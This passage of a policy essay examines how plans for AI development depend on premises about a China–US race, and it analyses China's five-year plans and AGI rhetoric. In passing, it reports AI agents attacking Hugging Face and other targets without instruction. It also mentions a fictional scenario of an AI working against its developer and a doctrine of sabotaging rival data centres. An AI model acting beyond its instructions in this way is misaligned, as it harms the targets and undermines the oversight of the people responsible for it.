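But Anthropic's recommendation doesn't depend on China wanting to reach AGI first. Anthropic warns in the introduction that China could end up "even overtaking America", yet in the detailed description of the bad future, Chinese models are still slightly less capable than American ones. The harm comes from China spreading its models quickly through its economy, army and hacking units, and selling cheap versions abroad. Most of that scenario would still hold if China were proven to have no AGI programme.

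Anthropic also has a reason to want a large lead over China that would apply even if China's safety practices were perfect. If the United States and China are nearly level, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

Anthropic is less consistent about whether being first brings lasting power. It objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. But it also argues that more computing power lets a country find better algorithms, and that this compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself", which is hard to distinguish from winning for good.

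Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to a Semafor report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

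That competitor does not have to be Chinese. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI and Google would therefore usually keep Anthropic from having a significant lead even if every Chinese laboratory closed, so the condition does not depend on any of the six premises about China.

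### Amodei's case for slowing down

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this could outrun people's ability to control them. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

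He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
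- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that such agreements must deal with the risk of secret cheating.

Part of Amodei's reasoning about a pause does not involve China. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He believes current models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

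Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He pairs the slowdown with chip controls, protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. His main recommendation would therefore be stronger without most of the six premises. If China were further behind, more careful, or willing to hold back too, American companies could safely slow down more. The exception is the premise that the Chinese state can direct its AI companies. If it could not, China would be a weaker rival but also a less useful partner for the third step.

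Amodei takes this limit largely for granted. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances also determine who is powerful. Bauschard doubts that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to make all of those irrelevant.

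Another critic, Lorenzo Falcucci, thinks the wording itself does harm. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to *The Straits Times*, he accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but finds it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate with people who call it "militarily existential". He cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats, though he acknowledges that it did not cover political leaders.

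Amodei's second essay on the subject, in November, kept the same structure. He asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he still ruled out stopping altogether, because authoritarian states must not develop more powerful AI first. He also wanted Congress to pair the rules with chip controls and limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that a company can slow down a little without any promise from China.

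In his September essay, Amodei linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name. A general call to build AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up does not depend on any of the six premises, which matter only once someone has to decide what pace would be too slow.

### Building up and threatening sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much more alarmed case in "Situational Awareness" (2024). He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that a lead of only months could be decisive once AI began to improve itself. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to beat China.

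Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to wake up to AGI, and wrote of what would happen "if and when" it mobilised. He did not claim that China was already racing, so the absence of a Chinese AGI programme in 2024 does not refute him. As evidence that China could compete, he cited its ability to make 7-nanometre chips and its rapid construction of power stations, and he expected its spies to exploit weak security at American laboratories. The main reason for the build-up he recommended disappears if China never mobilises, if it cannot catch up, or if reaching AGI first brings no lasting power.

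Aschenbrenner wanted an agreement with China once the United States was clearly going to win the race. The United States would offer to share the benefits of superintelligence and leave China alone, in return for rules against the spread of the technology. But Chinese leaders who expected such an offer from a far more powerful United States would have strong reason to mobilise before then, or to attack while they still could. He recognised the danger of "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort, and hoped that the offer would prevent them.

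He also had a financial interest in being believed. Soon after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. According to Transformer, the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases its plan on sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt and Wang had both spent years warning Washington about China, but in this paper they argued against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They thought China would not passively let the United States build a weapon that could dominate it.

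Their alternative is "mutual assured AI malfunction", a name modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. One government sees that a rival is getting close to an AI that would let it dominate everyone else, or that it might lose control of.
2. That government cannot accept either outcome, so it sabotages the project. It could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks on the training of the model, and go as far as bombing the data centre.
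3. Each government expects the other to do this, so neither tries to seize dominance in the first place.

The threat is credible because damaging a project is much easier than completing one. Data centres are large, hard to hide and easy to break.

This plan doesn't depend on China wanting to reach AGI first, being close to it, or being careless. Even a country that is years behind can attack a data centre. The plan does depend on governments believing that being first brings lasting power, since otherwise they would have little reason to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They base the plan mainly on how states respond to threats to their survival, so it requires little evidence about Beijing's AI programme.

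The same belief makes the plan dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AGI, and think it especially plausible if a government cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others. They still consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing. Deterrence depends heavily on whether each side can see how far the other has got, because a mistaken assessment could lead one side to attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

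### From a forecast of racing to plans for an agreement

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a fictional account of the next few years. In the story, Chinese leaders merge their companies' research into a single state-led effort and steal the best American model. The leading American company then finds signs that its newest AI is working against it, and has to decide whether to slow down with China close behind. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, superintelligence causes human extinction in one of the story's two endings and an irreversible concentration of power in the other.

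AI 2027 was a forecast and made no central recommendation, so the deletion test doesn't apply to it. Its plot relies on China wanting superintelligence, directing its companies and staying close behind the United States. Its underlying warning needs fewer assumptions, because competition among American companies could also push a laboratory to continue development after seeing signs of danger.

The same group, AI Futures Project, followed it in July 2026 with a recommendation, *AI 2040*, which sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow down. In the scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the deal as verified and radically transparent. The deal would ban runaway self-improvement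 but let AI spread through the economy, which would still roughly double in size every year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario, calls a joint system of regulation the plan's "linchpin".

Plan A works only if the Chinese state can direct its AI companies, since otherwise DeepSeek and Alibaba could ignore any promise Beijing made. The state's power therefore helps make an agreement possible, though American writers usually treat it as a reason to fear a race. Plan A also requires the sixth premise to be false, at least when inspectors can check that both sides are complying. It doesn't depend on whether China aims to build AGI first. If China were far behind, a deal would be less urgent because the United States could slow down by itself for a while.

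The group's individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. They estimate a chance of about 48 percent that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman thinks that a scenario cannot test a policy if it just assumes the political change the policy needs. A commenter on the announcement similarly said that a politician who does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to want a deal with China about it.

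These objections are strong against Plan A as a prediction, but the AI Futures Project presents it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". An unlikely plan can still be worth pursuing if the more likely outcomes are much worse, though governments would need another plan in case negotiations failed.

Other groups would go further. "A Narrow Path" (2024), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and several co-authors, proposes prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, proposed in 2025 that the United States and China lead an agreement to limit the scale of AI training and monitor advanced chips.

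People who support such a ban think that nobody could control superintelligence, so being first would bring no lasting power. On this view, the country that races alone in the payoff table would get a disaster, along with everyone else, instead of 4. Both governments would then have a selfish reason to stop, without having to trust the other's goodwill. This works only if leaders in both countries believe that superintelligence can't be controlled. If Chinese leaders thought they could control it, they would still have a reason to race, and a ban would depend on inspection and enforcement. Like Plan A, these proposals work only if the Chinese state can hold its companies to the agreement. A pause could also break down, and a race that restarted with a larger stock of chips might go faster than the present one.

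### What survives when a premise is false

In the table, "aim" means that China aims to build AGI first, "direction" means that its state can direct the effort, and "closeness" means that it could overtake the United States. "Less care" and "lasting power" are the fourth and fifth premises, and "no matching" means that China would not match restraint. If a premise is not in a recommendation's row, the recommendation still holds without it.

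| Plan | Main recommendation | Fails without | Weaker without |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | Democracies build fast and deny autocracies chips | Lasting power | Aim, closeness, no matching |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Do not pause without a significant lead | None | None |
| *2028* | Tighten chip controls and extend the lead | None | Direction, closeness, less care, lasting power, no matching |
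| "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Slow down as far as the lead allows | None | Direction |
| "Situational Awareness" | Build up quickly to beat China | Aim, closeness, lasting power | Direction, no matching |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | Deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage | Lasting power | Direction, no matching |
| AI 2027 | None (a forecast) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| AI 2040: Plan A | A verified deal between the United States and China | Direction | Closeness |
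| MIRI's agreement and "A Narrow Path" | An international ban on superintelligence | Direction | Closeness |

Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, a reader who thinks Anthropic cares mostly about AGI would say that *2028* becomes much weaker if China isn't aiming for AGI.

Public debate over whether China is racing is mostly about China's aims, but of the plans covered here, only "Situational Awareness" depends on China wanting to reach AGI first. More of the plans depend on the belief that reaching AGI first brings lasting power. Proof that followers always catch up would therefore change more of the recommendations than proof that Beijing has no AGI programme.

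In *2028*, Anthropic gives several independent reasons for the same policy, so the case for it still holds if any single premise is removed. This also makes it hard to say what evidence would change Anthropic's mind, because several premises would have to fail together.

The premises also affect each other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones partly by learning from their released models, published research and proven techniques. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and China might fail to overtake the United States even if it refused to slow down. Someone who accepts this argument could support American regulation even without a treaty, whatever they think of China's goodwill.

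### How far the premise is unexamined

The people who write safety plans only partly fit Transformer's complaint that many influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington treat the race with China as fact. In *2028*, Anthropic argues for its view of China with court cases, chip forecasts and test results that a critic can check. Aschenbrenner also argued for his view, though much of what he wrote was a prediction about what Chinese leaders would do later.

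The charge is fairer against Amodei's two best-known essays. The argument of "Machines of Loving Grace" does not depend on a detailed picture of China, and "We Must Pace the Frontier" treats a Chinese lead as a grave danger without much argument. Amodei could reply that his company had published the evidence four months earlier in *2028*. But *2028* is weakest on China's aims and ambiguous about whether a lead would last, and the limit he sets on how far democracies can slow down depends on how bad losing that lead would be.

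A third group of writers rejects the premise or does not depend on it. Rendall and colleagues deny that China appears set on racing to superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute both that a race is under way and that winning it would bring domination. The proposals of Hendrycks and his co-authors and of treaty supporters do not require China to have an AGI programme. These writers make other assumptions that need just as much examination. Supporters of a treaty have to show that China would comply or that inspectors would detect violations, and supporters of deterrence have to show that threats of sabotage would prevent a war rather than start one.

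Funders have mostly supported the strategy of holding China back. Open Philanthropy funded the Georgetown centre, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden presidency. It also granted OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

The foundation could have made these grants without accepting all six premises. A funder who thought only that AI was dangerous and that China was close behind could also support chip controls, because slower progress in China would give American companies more time to be careful.

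## Whether the Chinese state aims to reach AGI first

The first of the six premises is that China aims to build AGI before anyone else. "China" could mean the Communist Party's leaders or the companies that train the models, and they may not want the same thing. Several of the companies' chief executives talk openly about AGI, but the party's leaders seldom do, so outsiders have to infer the leaders' aims from published plans, speeches and articles in party newspapers.

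### How a plan takes effect

Few of these documents oblige anyone to do anything specific. The most authoritative is the five-year plan, which the national legislature adopts. The current one, the 15th, dates from March 2026 and runs to 2030. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a full English translation, lists 20 headline indicators. Eight are binding, including forest cover, grain capacity and carbon emissions per unit of GDP, and the government assigns responsibility for meeting them. The other twelve are "anticipatory", which means that the government tries to create the conditions for meeting them. None of the 20 is about AI. The closest is an anticipatory indicator, the core digital industries' share of GDP, which the government expects to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent.

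Most of the plan consists of tasks without numbers, which pass down through the government in stages:

1. Ministries write plans for their own fields. Provinces write plans too, and the central planners check them against the national one.
2. Annual plans divide the work by year, and the central budget gives priority to the major tasks and projects in the national plan.
3. Regions and departments report their progress to the Party's Central Committee. The Party also assesses officials' performance, which affects their chances of promotion.

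An ambitious official therefore has reason to act even on a vague phrase, and to choose the part of it that will produce visible results. A factory that uses AI is easier to show a superior than progress towards AGI, so this system probably favours diffusion whatever the leaders intend. After the State Council issued its national AI plan in 2017, for example, the industry ministry wrote a three-year action plan to carry it out. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, a translation of that action plan, shows that the ministry concentrated on bringing AI into manufacturing.

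The system also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo says he thinks five-year plans long ago became "high-level guidance". Speeches and meetings of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, are looser still. They don't commit anyone to a budget, but officials learn from them what their superiors care about.

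### Three plans

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017, translated by DigiChina) is the most openly competitive of the three main texts. In it, the State Council describes AI as "a new focus of international competition", wants China to have a "first-mover advantage", and aims to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The numerical targets, however, are for the size of the core AI industry, which was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

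The same plan includes some very ambitious research goals, such as combining human and machine intelligence so that learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". A reader could cite that line as evidence of an early AGI programme, though it concerns systems that blend people and machines. The plan mentions general AI itself within one item in a list of eight areas of basic theory.

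The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is almost entirely about using AI. It set targets for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and to be used everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, considers these numbers aspirational. In her view, they are meant to guide the efforts of officials and firms, and the details are in sectoral and provincial plans.

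It is also unclear what 70 percent penetration would mean. According to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), information released before a July 2026 conference put AI adoption in major Chinese industries at more than 80 percent. That is already above the target for 2027, which China had set less than a year earlier. Probably either the two figures measure different things or a company counts as an adopter after doing very little.

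The 15th Five-Year Plan brought general AI into China's main planning document. In a passage about algorithms, the government encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A list of research projects also includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", under brain science. These are brief mentions in a document that is about 180 pages long in English translation. The AI+ Initiative gets most of a chapter, plus a box on the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

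| Text | General AI | Diffusion | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI plan, 2017 | Part of one item among eight areas of theory, plus a goal for human-machine systems | Long sections on industry and society | Size of the AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
| AI+ Initiative, 2025 | No mention of the term | Nearly the whole document | 70 percent penetration by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 |
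| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | One clause on exploring paths, plus one brain-science project | A chapter and a six-part box | None for AI among the 20 headline indicators |

AI is far more prominent in China's 15th Five-Year Plan than in the 14th. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the 2021 one. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in the Beijing organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, gives a count of 30 for the new plan, presumably because it defines a mention differently. These counts cover AI in general, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the government has become more interested in AGI.

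The plan's most forceful language is a better guide to its priorities than how often it mentions a topic. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models come in the next section instead, along with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, where the government promises to strengthen research and speed up breakthroughs. The push for chips could help an AGI programme, which would need them, but China would want its own chips anyway because the United States restricts its access to foreign ones.

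### What 通用人工智能 means

EUCLERA translates 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) as "general AI". The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", so the ambiguity between AGI and general-purpose AI lies in the first two, 通用. The 2017 plan's translators rendered the phrase as "common AI", which few readers would take to mean human-level AI.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, gives the key clause in the new plan as 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore general AI development paths". The English translation adds "actively" and "towards", which have no equivalent in the Chinese. "Towards" suggests that China has yet to reach general AI, whereas the original could equally refer to ways of developing a kind of technology that already exists.

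Officials' use of 通用 elsewhere favours translating it as "general-purpose". In June 2025 the industry ministry told its departments to coordinate 通用大模型 and 行业专用大模型, meaning general-purpose large models and models for particular industries. In the first term, 通用 does not mean "human-level". The 15th plan makes the same contrast in the sentence immediately after the one about general AI.

In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能 ("general AI"), the first time the top leaders had used the term. ChinaTalk reports that a couple of months later an opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, referred to the Politburo meeting and explained the term by contrasting it with "specialized AI". The article described general AI as AI that can do many different tasks, and as still in its "early stages". Party media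 often clarify big announcements in this way, so the article probably reflects how officials were supposed to understand the term.

But some Chinese institutions clearly use the phrase for something closer to AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, backed by the city government and the science ministry, has the phrase in its Chinese name. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. The wording of the 15th plan also fits this meaning fairly well, since the government would have less need to "explore" paths to general-purpose chatbots, which were already common commercial products in China by 2026.

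AI Safety in China reads the clause as a cautious reference to AGI, but warns that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily have the same connotations as the English one. It also points out that "exploring pathways" implies neither a short timeline nor confidence in any particular method. Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to DigiChina's forum, prefers the translation "general-purpose AI". She notes that the term appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, and infers that officials regard general AI as a longer-term goal.

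The ambiguity may be deliberate, since it allows researchers who want to build AGI and officials who want useful software to support the same sentence. Even if the phrase means AGI in the full sense, the government has said only that it wants to explore AGI. The race premise depends on China wanting to reach AGI before anyone else, and neither translation shows whether it does.

### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

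Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, makes the most detailed case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that AGI has gone from an implicit to an explicit goal since 2017. He thinks the Party wants diffusion for the growth and political support it brings, and frontier research for control of the most important technology, and that analysts are wrong to treat the two as alternatives.

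His best evidence comes from local governments and research institutes. The Beijing institute opened in 2020, and in 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI" through robotics and brain-inspired systems. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided general AI into subfields such as embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence.

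Events since then have partly supported Johnson. In March 2026, five months after his article appeared, the national government adopted a clause nearly identical to the phrase 探索通用人工智能新路径 in Beijing's 2023 municipal measures. The idea moved from the capital's local policy to the national plan, much as he described. He also expected more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability, but the plan's headline indicators include neither.

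The local programmes are less impressive given what they fund. Inner Mongolia and Anhui both held competitions with "general artificial intelligence" in the title, but the entries were applications. Winners in Anhui could receive large subsidies if they brought their projects to the province. A provincial government that wants to attract businesses has good reason to use a fashionable term for an ordinary industrial policy.

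Johnson's reading of the national texts is weaker. He cites the 2017 plan's goal of AI with "strong generalization capabilities" as a sign that the state was already interested in AGI. In machine learning, generalization normally means doing well on data outside the training set, which narrow systems such as spam filters also have to do. He also claims that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the phrase 通用人工智能, although he quotes it from the 2017 plan earlier in the same article.

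He makes his strongest claim about the AI+ Initiative, which he believes "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". The Chinese phrases he quotes from it refer to AI agents, scientific models, and firms organised around AI, and none includes the words for general AI. If all of these count as "applied AGI", then any government with an ambitious AI policy is pursuing AGI, including many that nobody thinks are in a race.

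Xi Jinping's statements are more useful to Johnson's case. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to enter the field's unexplored frontiers. In April 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, he told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势. Johnson translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but the Chinese has no word for "decisive" and is closer to "seize the early opportunity and win an advantage". Xi clearly wants China to be ahead in AI, but leaders talk this way about many industries, and he did not say China should be first to AGI.

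At least one senior adviser seems to take both AGI and great power rivalry seriously. Gao Wen heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. In a February 2025 *People's Daily* article quoted by ChinaTalk, he wrote that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI" ("strong AI" is an older term for something close to AGI). He also called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

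### The case that it is not racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument in The Wire China relies less on the exact wording of the plans. They say the advisers who do not expect AGI soon see today's methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it. They also doubt that the top leaders want AGI as people in Silicon Valley define it. The leaders' declared priority is to move the economy away from cheap exports, and AI is useful for that long before it matches a human.

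Their most persuasive evidence is how the government responded to Chinese companies' success. During 2024, DeepSeek and Zhipu released models that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke rate as equal to the best Western models. The government then put more effort into adoption, through the AI+ Initiative, whereas a government that wanted to reach AGI first might have concentrated its resources on the next generation of models. Their article came out before the 15th plan, so their point that AGI was not a national priority now needs a small correction. The plan includes AGI, or something like it, but still sets no target or deadline.

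ChinaTalk's debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", published in early 2025, gives two similar examples of leaders' statements producing very little that resembled a race once officials had to fund them. After the Politburo's statement on general AI in 2023, the industry ministry made "AGI" a focus of a funding round, but the projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of around 100,000. The ministry also put AGI in the same category as humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

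In the second example, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report. The report later promised "the extensive application of large AI models" and support for AI-enabled phones and computers. If Liang hoped to persuade the premier to back AGI, he didn't succeed. The Believer could reply that a work report is the wrong place to look for an AGI goal, since it covers the whole economy for a single year.

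The two also disagree about a statement by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of a central commission on science and technology, that China would "not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Skeptic thinks someone in a race would not talk this way, while the Believer sees the statement as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming the Americans. It should carry little weight, because Ding had a reason to say it whether or not it was true.

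The Believer makes a better argument by pointing out that some prominent people in China have warned that AGI could threaten humanity's survival, which they wouldn't worry about if they thought AGI was impossible. The warnings suggest that the idea of AGI has reached the Chinese elite. But they are poor evidence that China wants to get there first, because someone who fears AGI has a reason to be wary of building it quickly.

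ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic in the debate, mainly because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. A Believer would probably answer, as Johnson does, that a state can promote diffusion and seek AGI at once. That is true, so the number of pages about factories and hospitals is weak evidence against an AGI programme. The ministry's small data centres and the work report are stronger evidence, because in each case officials could have supported AGI and chose something else.

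### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies do want to build AGI. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared pursuing it to the Long March, the Communist army's year-long retreat in the 1930s. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has spoken of research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world".

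Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has given a commercial reason for pursuing AGI, which he defines as AI that can do more than 80 percent of what humans can. He reasons that because wages make up about half of world GDP, AGI would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025 he went further, calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Not everyone in the industry agrees. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, has said that the most powerful AI is "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knows how to reach it. The start-up 01.AI has pulled back from building its own foundation models, the large general models that other products run on.

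These statements are fairly good evidence that some leading Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI, though chief executives also use such language to attract staff and investors. Johnson presents Wu's remark as a sign that the "Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", but statements by company executives are poor evidence of the state's views. Treating Sam Altman's ambitions as US government policy would be a similar mistake. How far Beijing can steer companies like Alibaba is a separate question, but Wu's speech can't show that Beijing set his goals.

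Costigan's interpretation fits the evidence better. Liang can talk about AGI in public without getting into trouble, so the government evidently tolerates the ambition. The government also uses its plans and slogans to tell companies that AGI should not be their only approach to AI. So even if the Chinese state is not racing to AGI, a Chinese company close to the frontier could still get ahead if American companies slowed down.

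### What silence can show

The case that China is not racing to AGI relies partly on public documents not mentioning a programme to get there first. This is weak evidence against a secret programme, which published plans would usually omit. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent estimate that China has a secret programme to reach AGI first, and thinks published plans would omit such a programme nine times out of ten. Finding no mention of one should lower the estimate only to about 9 percent.

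The inference is stronger if the search covers more than plans. Suppose a programme would have only a one in five chance of leaving no trace in budgets, construction, staffing or the press. Someone who looked in all those places and found nothing should lower the estimate from 10 percent to about 2 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration. How much finding nothing should lower the estimate depends on where people have looked and how hard a programme would be to hide.

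Public texts can also go out of date. The 14th Five-Year Plan, adopted in 2021, treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and by 2025, a year before the next five-year plan, China had a national programme to put AI into every part of the economy. The leaders could change course on AGI just as quickly. The 15th plan allows for this, since the State Council can propose changes to it before 2030 and the government intends to start some major science projects for 2035 early.

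Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is the most important recent statement by a Chinese leader. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and encouraged open-source development, industrial upgrading and "scenario-based application", meaning AI for particular uses. He also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", which suggests he sees AI as more than an industrial tool. According to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026), he wanted AI to remain under human control and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

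Xi's four main points in the Shanghai speech were about openness, security, inclusiveness and international governance, none of which implies a goal of reaching AGI first. But he was addressing foreign leaders and offering help to developing countries, so he would have been unlikely to announce a race even if he had ordered one. His April 2025 speech to the Politburo, a domestic audience, was more competitive. The Shanghai speech is therefore better evidence of how China wants other countries to see it than of what its leaders have decided.

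ChinaTalk suggests watching for two changes together: a radical centralisation of resources and a new tone in public statements. More specifically, a state programme to reach AGI first would probably leave some of these signs:

- A Party or State Council document gives a named body responsibility for reaching a level of AI capability by a certain date.
- The government moves large numbers of advanced chips from scattered data centres into a few very large clusters, and reserves them for training.
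- Leading researchers leave DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies for a single state laboratory, or stop publishing.
- Companies that used to release their best models as open weights stop doing so at about the same time.
- *People's Daily* starts to explain 通用人工智能 as AI that equals or surpasses humans.

Each of these changes could have an innocent explanation. The 15th plan includes a national computing network and studies of whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters, which might look like the beginnings of an AGI project. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, interprets the network as an attempt to get more work out of scarce chips. A company might also stop releasing its models because it wants to charge for them. Several of these changes within a few months would be much harder to explain, particularly if the clusters were training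 models rather than serving customers.

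## How far the Chinese state directs AI development

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all talk about building AGI, while the Chinese government mostly asks AI companies for useful products. This difference would hardly matter if Beijing could redirect the companies at will. The second of the six premises is that it can, which many people assume because China is authoritarian.

"Directing" AI development can mean four things. A government can set goals for officials and companies. It can fund the work. It can control inputs that developers need, such as chips and skilled staff. It can also command a project by deciding what to build, who will build it and when it must be ready. There is plenty of evidence that Beijing sets goals, pays for data centres and controls inputs, but very little that it commands any project to build a frontier model.

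Official goals are the loosest form of state direction. The current five-year plan mostly promotes the use of AI, as the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also observes. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, calls the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". A company that pursues AGI goes well beyond the plan's goals, so those goals evidently don't determine what private laboratories work on.

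### The new national system

China's leaders call their way of mobilising research 新型举国体制, usually translated as the "new national system" (literally "new-type whole-nation system"). The state picks a strategic problem and gets ministries, universities, laboratories and companies to work on it together. In February 2026 Xi Jinping visited a technology park outside Beijing and told entrepreneurs, researchers and officials to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* report, quotes the remark.

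Johnson describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres, funds research programmes and competitions, and sets standards for evaluating models. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance then have to turn breakthroughs into something that works at scale. He sees the arrangement as a "single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power".

Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, describes much the same arrangement but draws a different conclusion. She summarises it with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show" (政府搭台, 企业唱戏). The state plans the power stations, data centres, chip supply and university places, and companies compete using these resources. She calls the result "managed pluralism".

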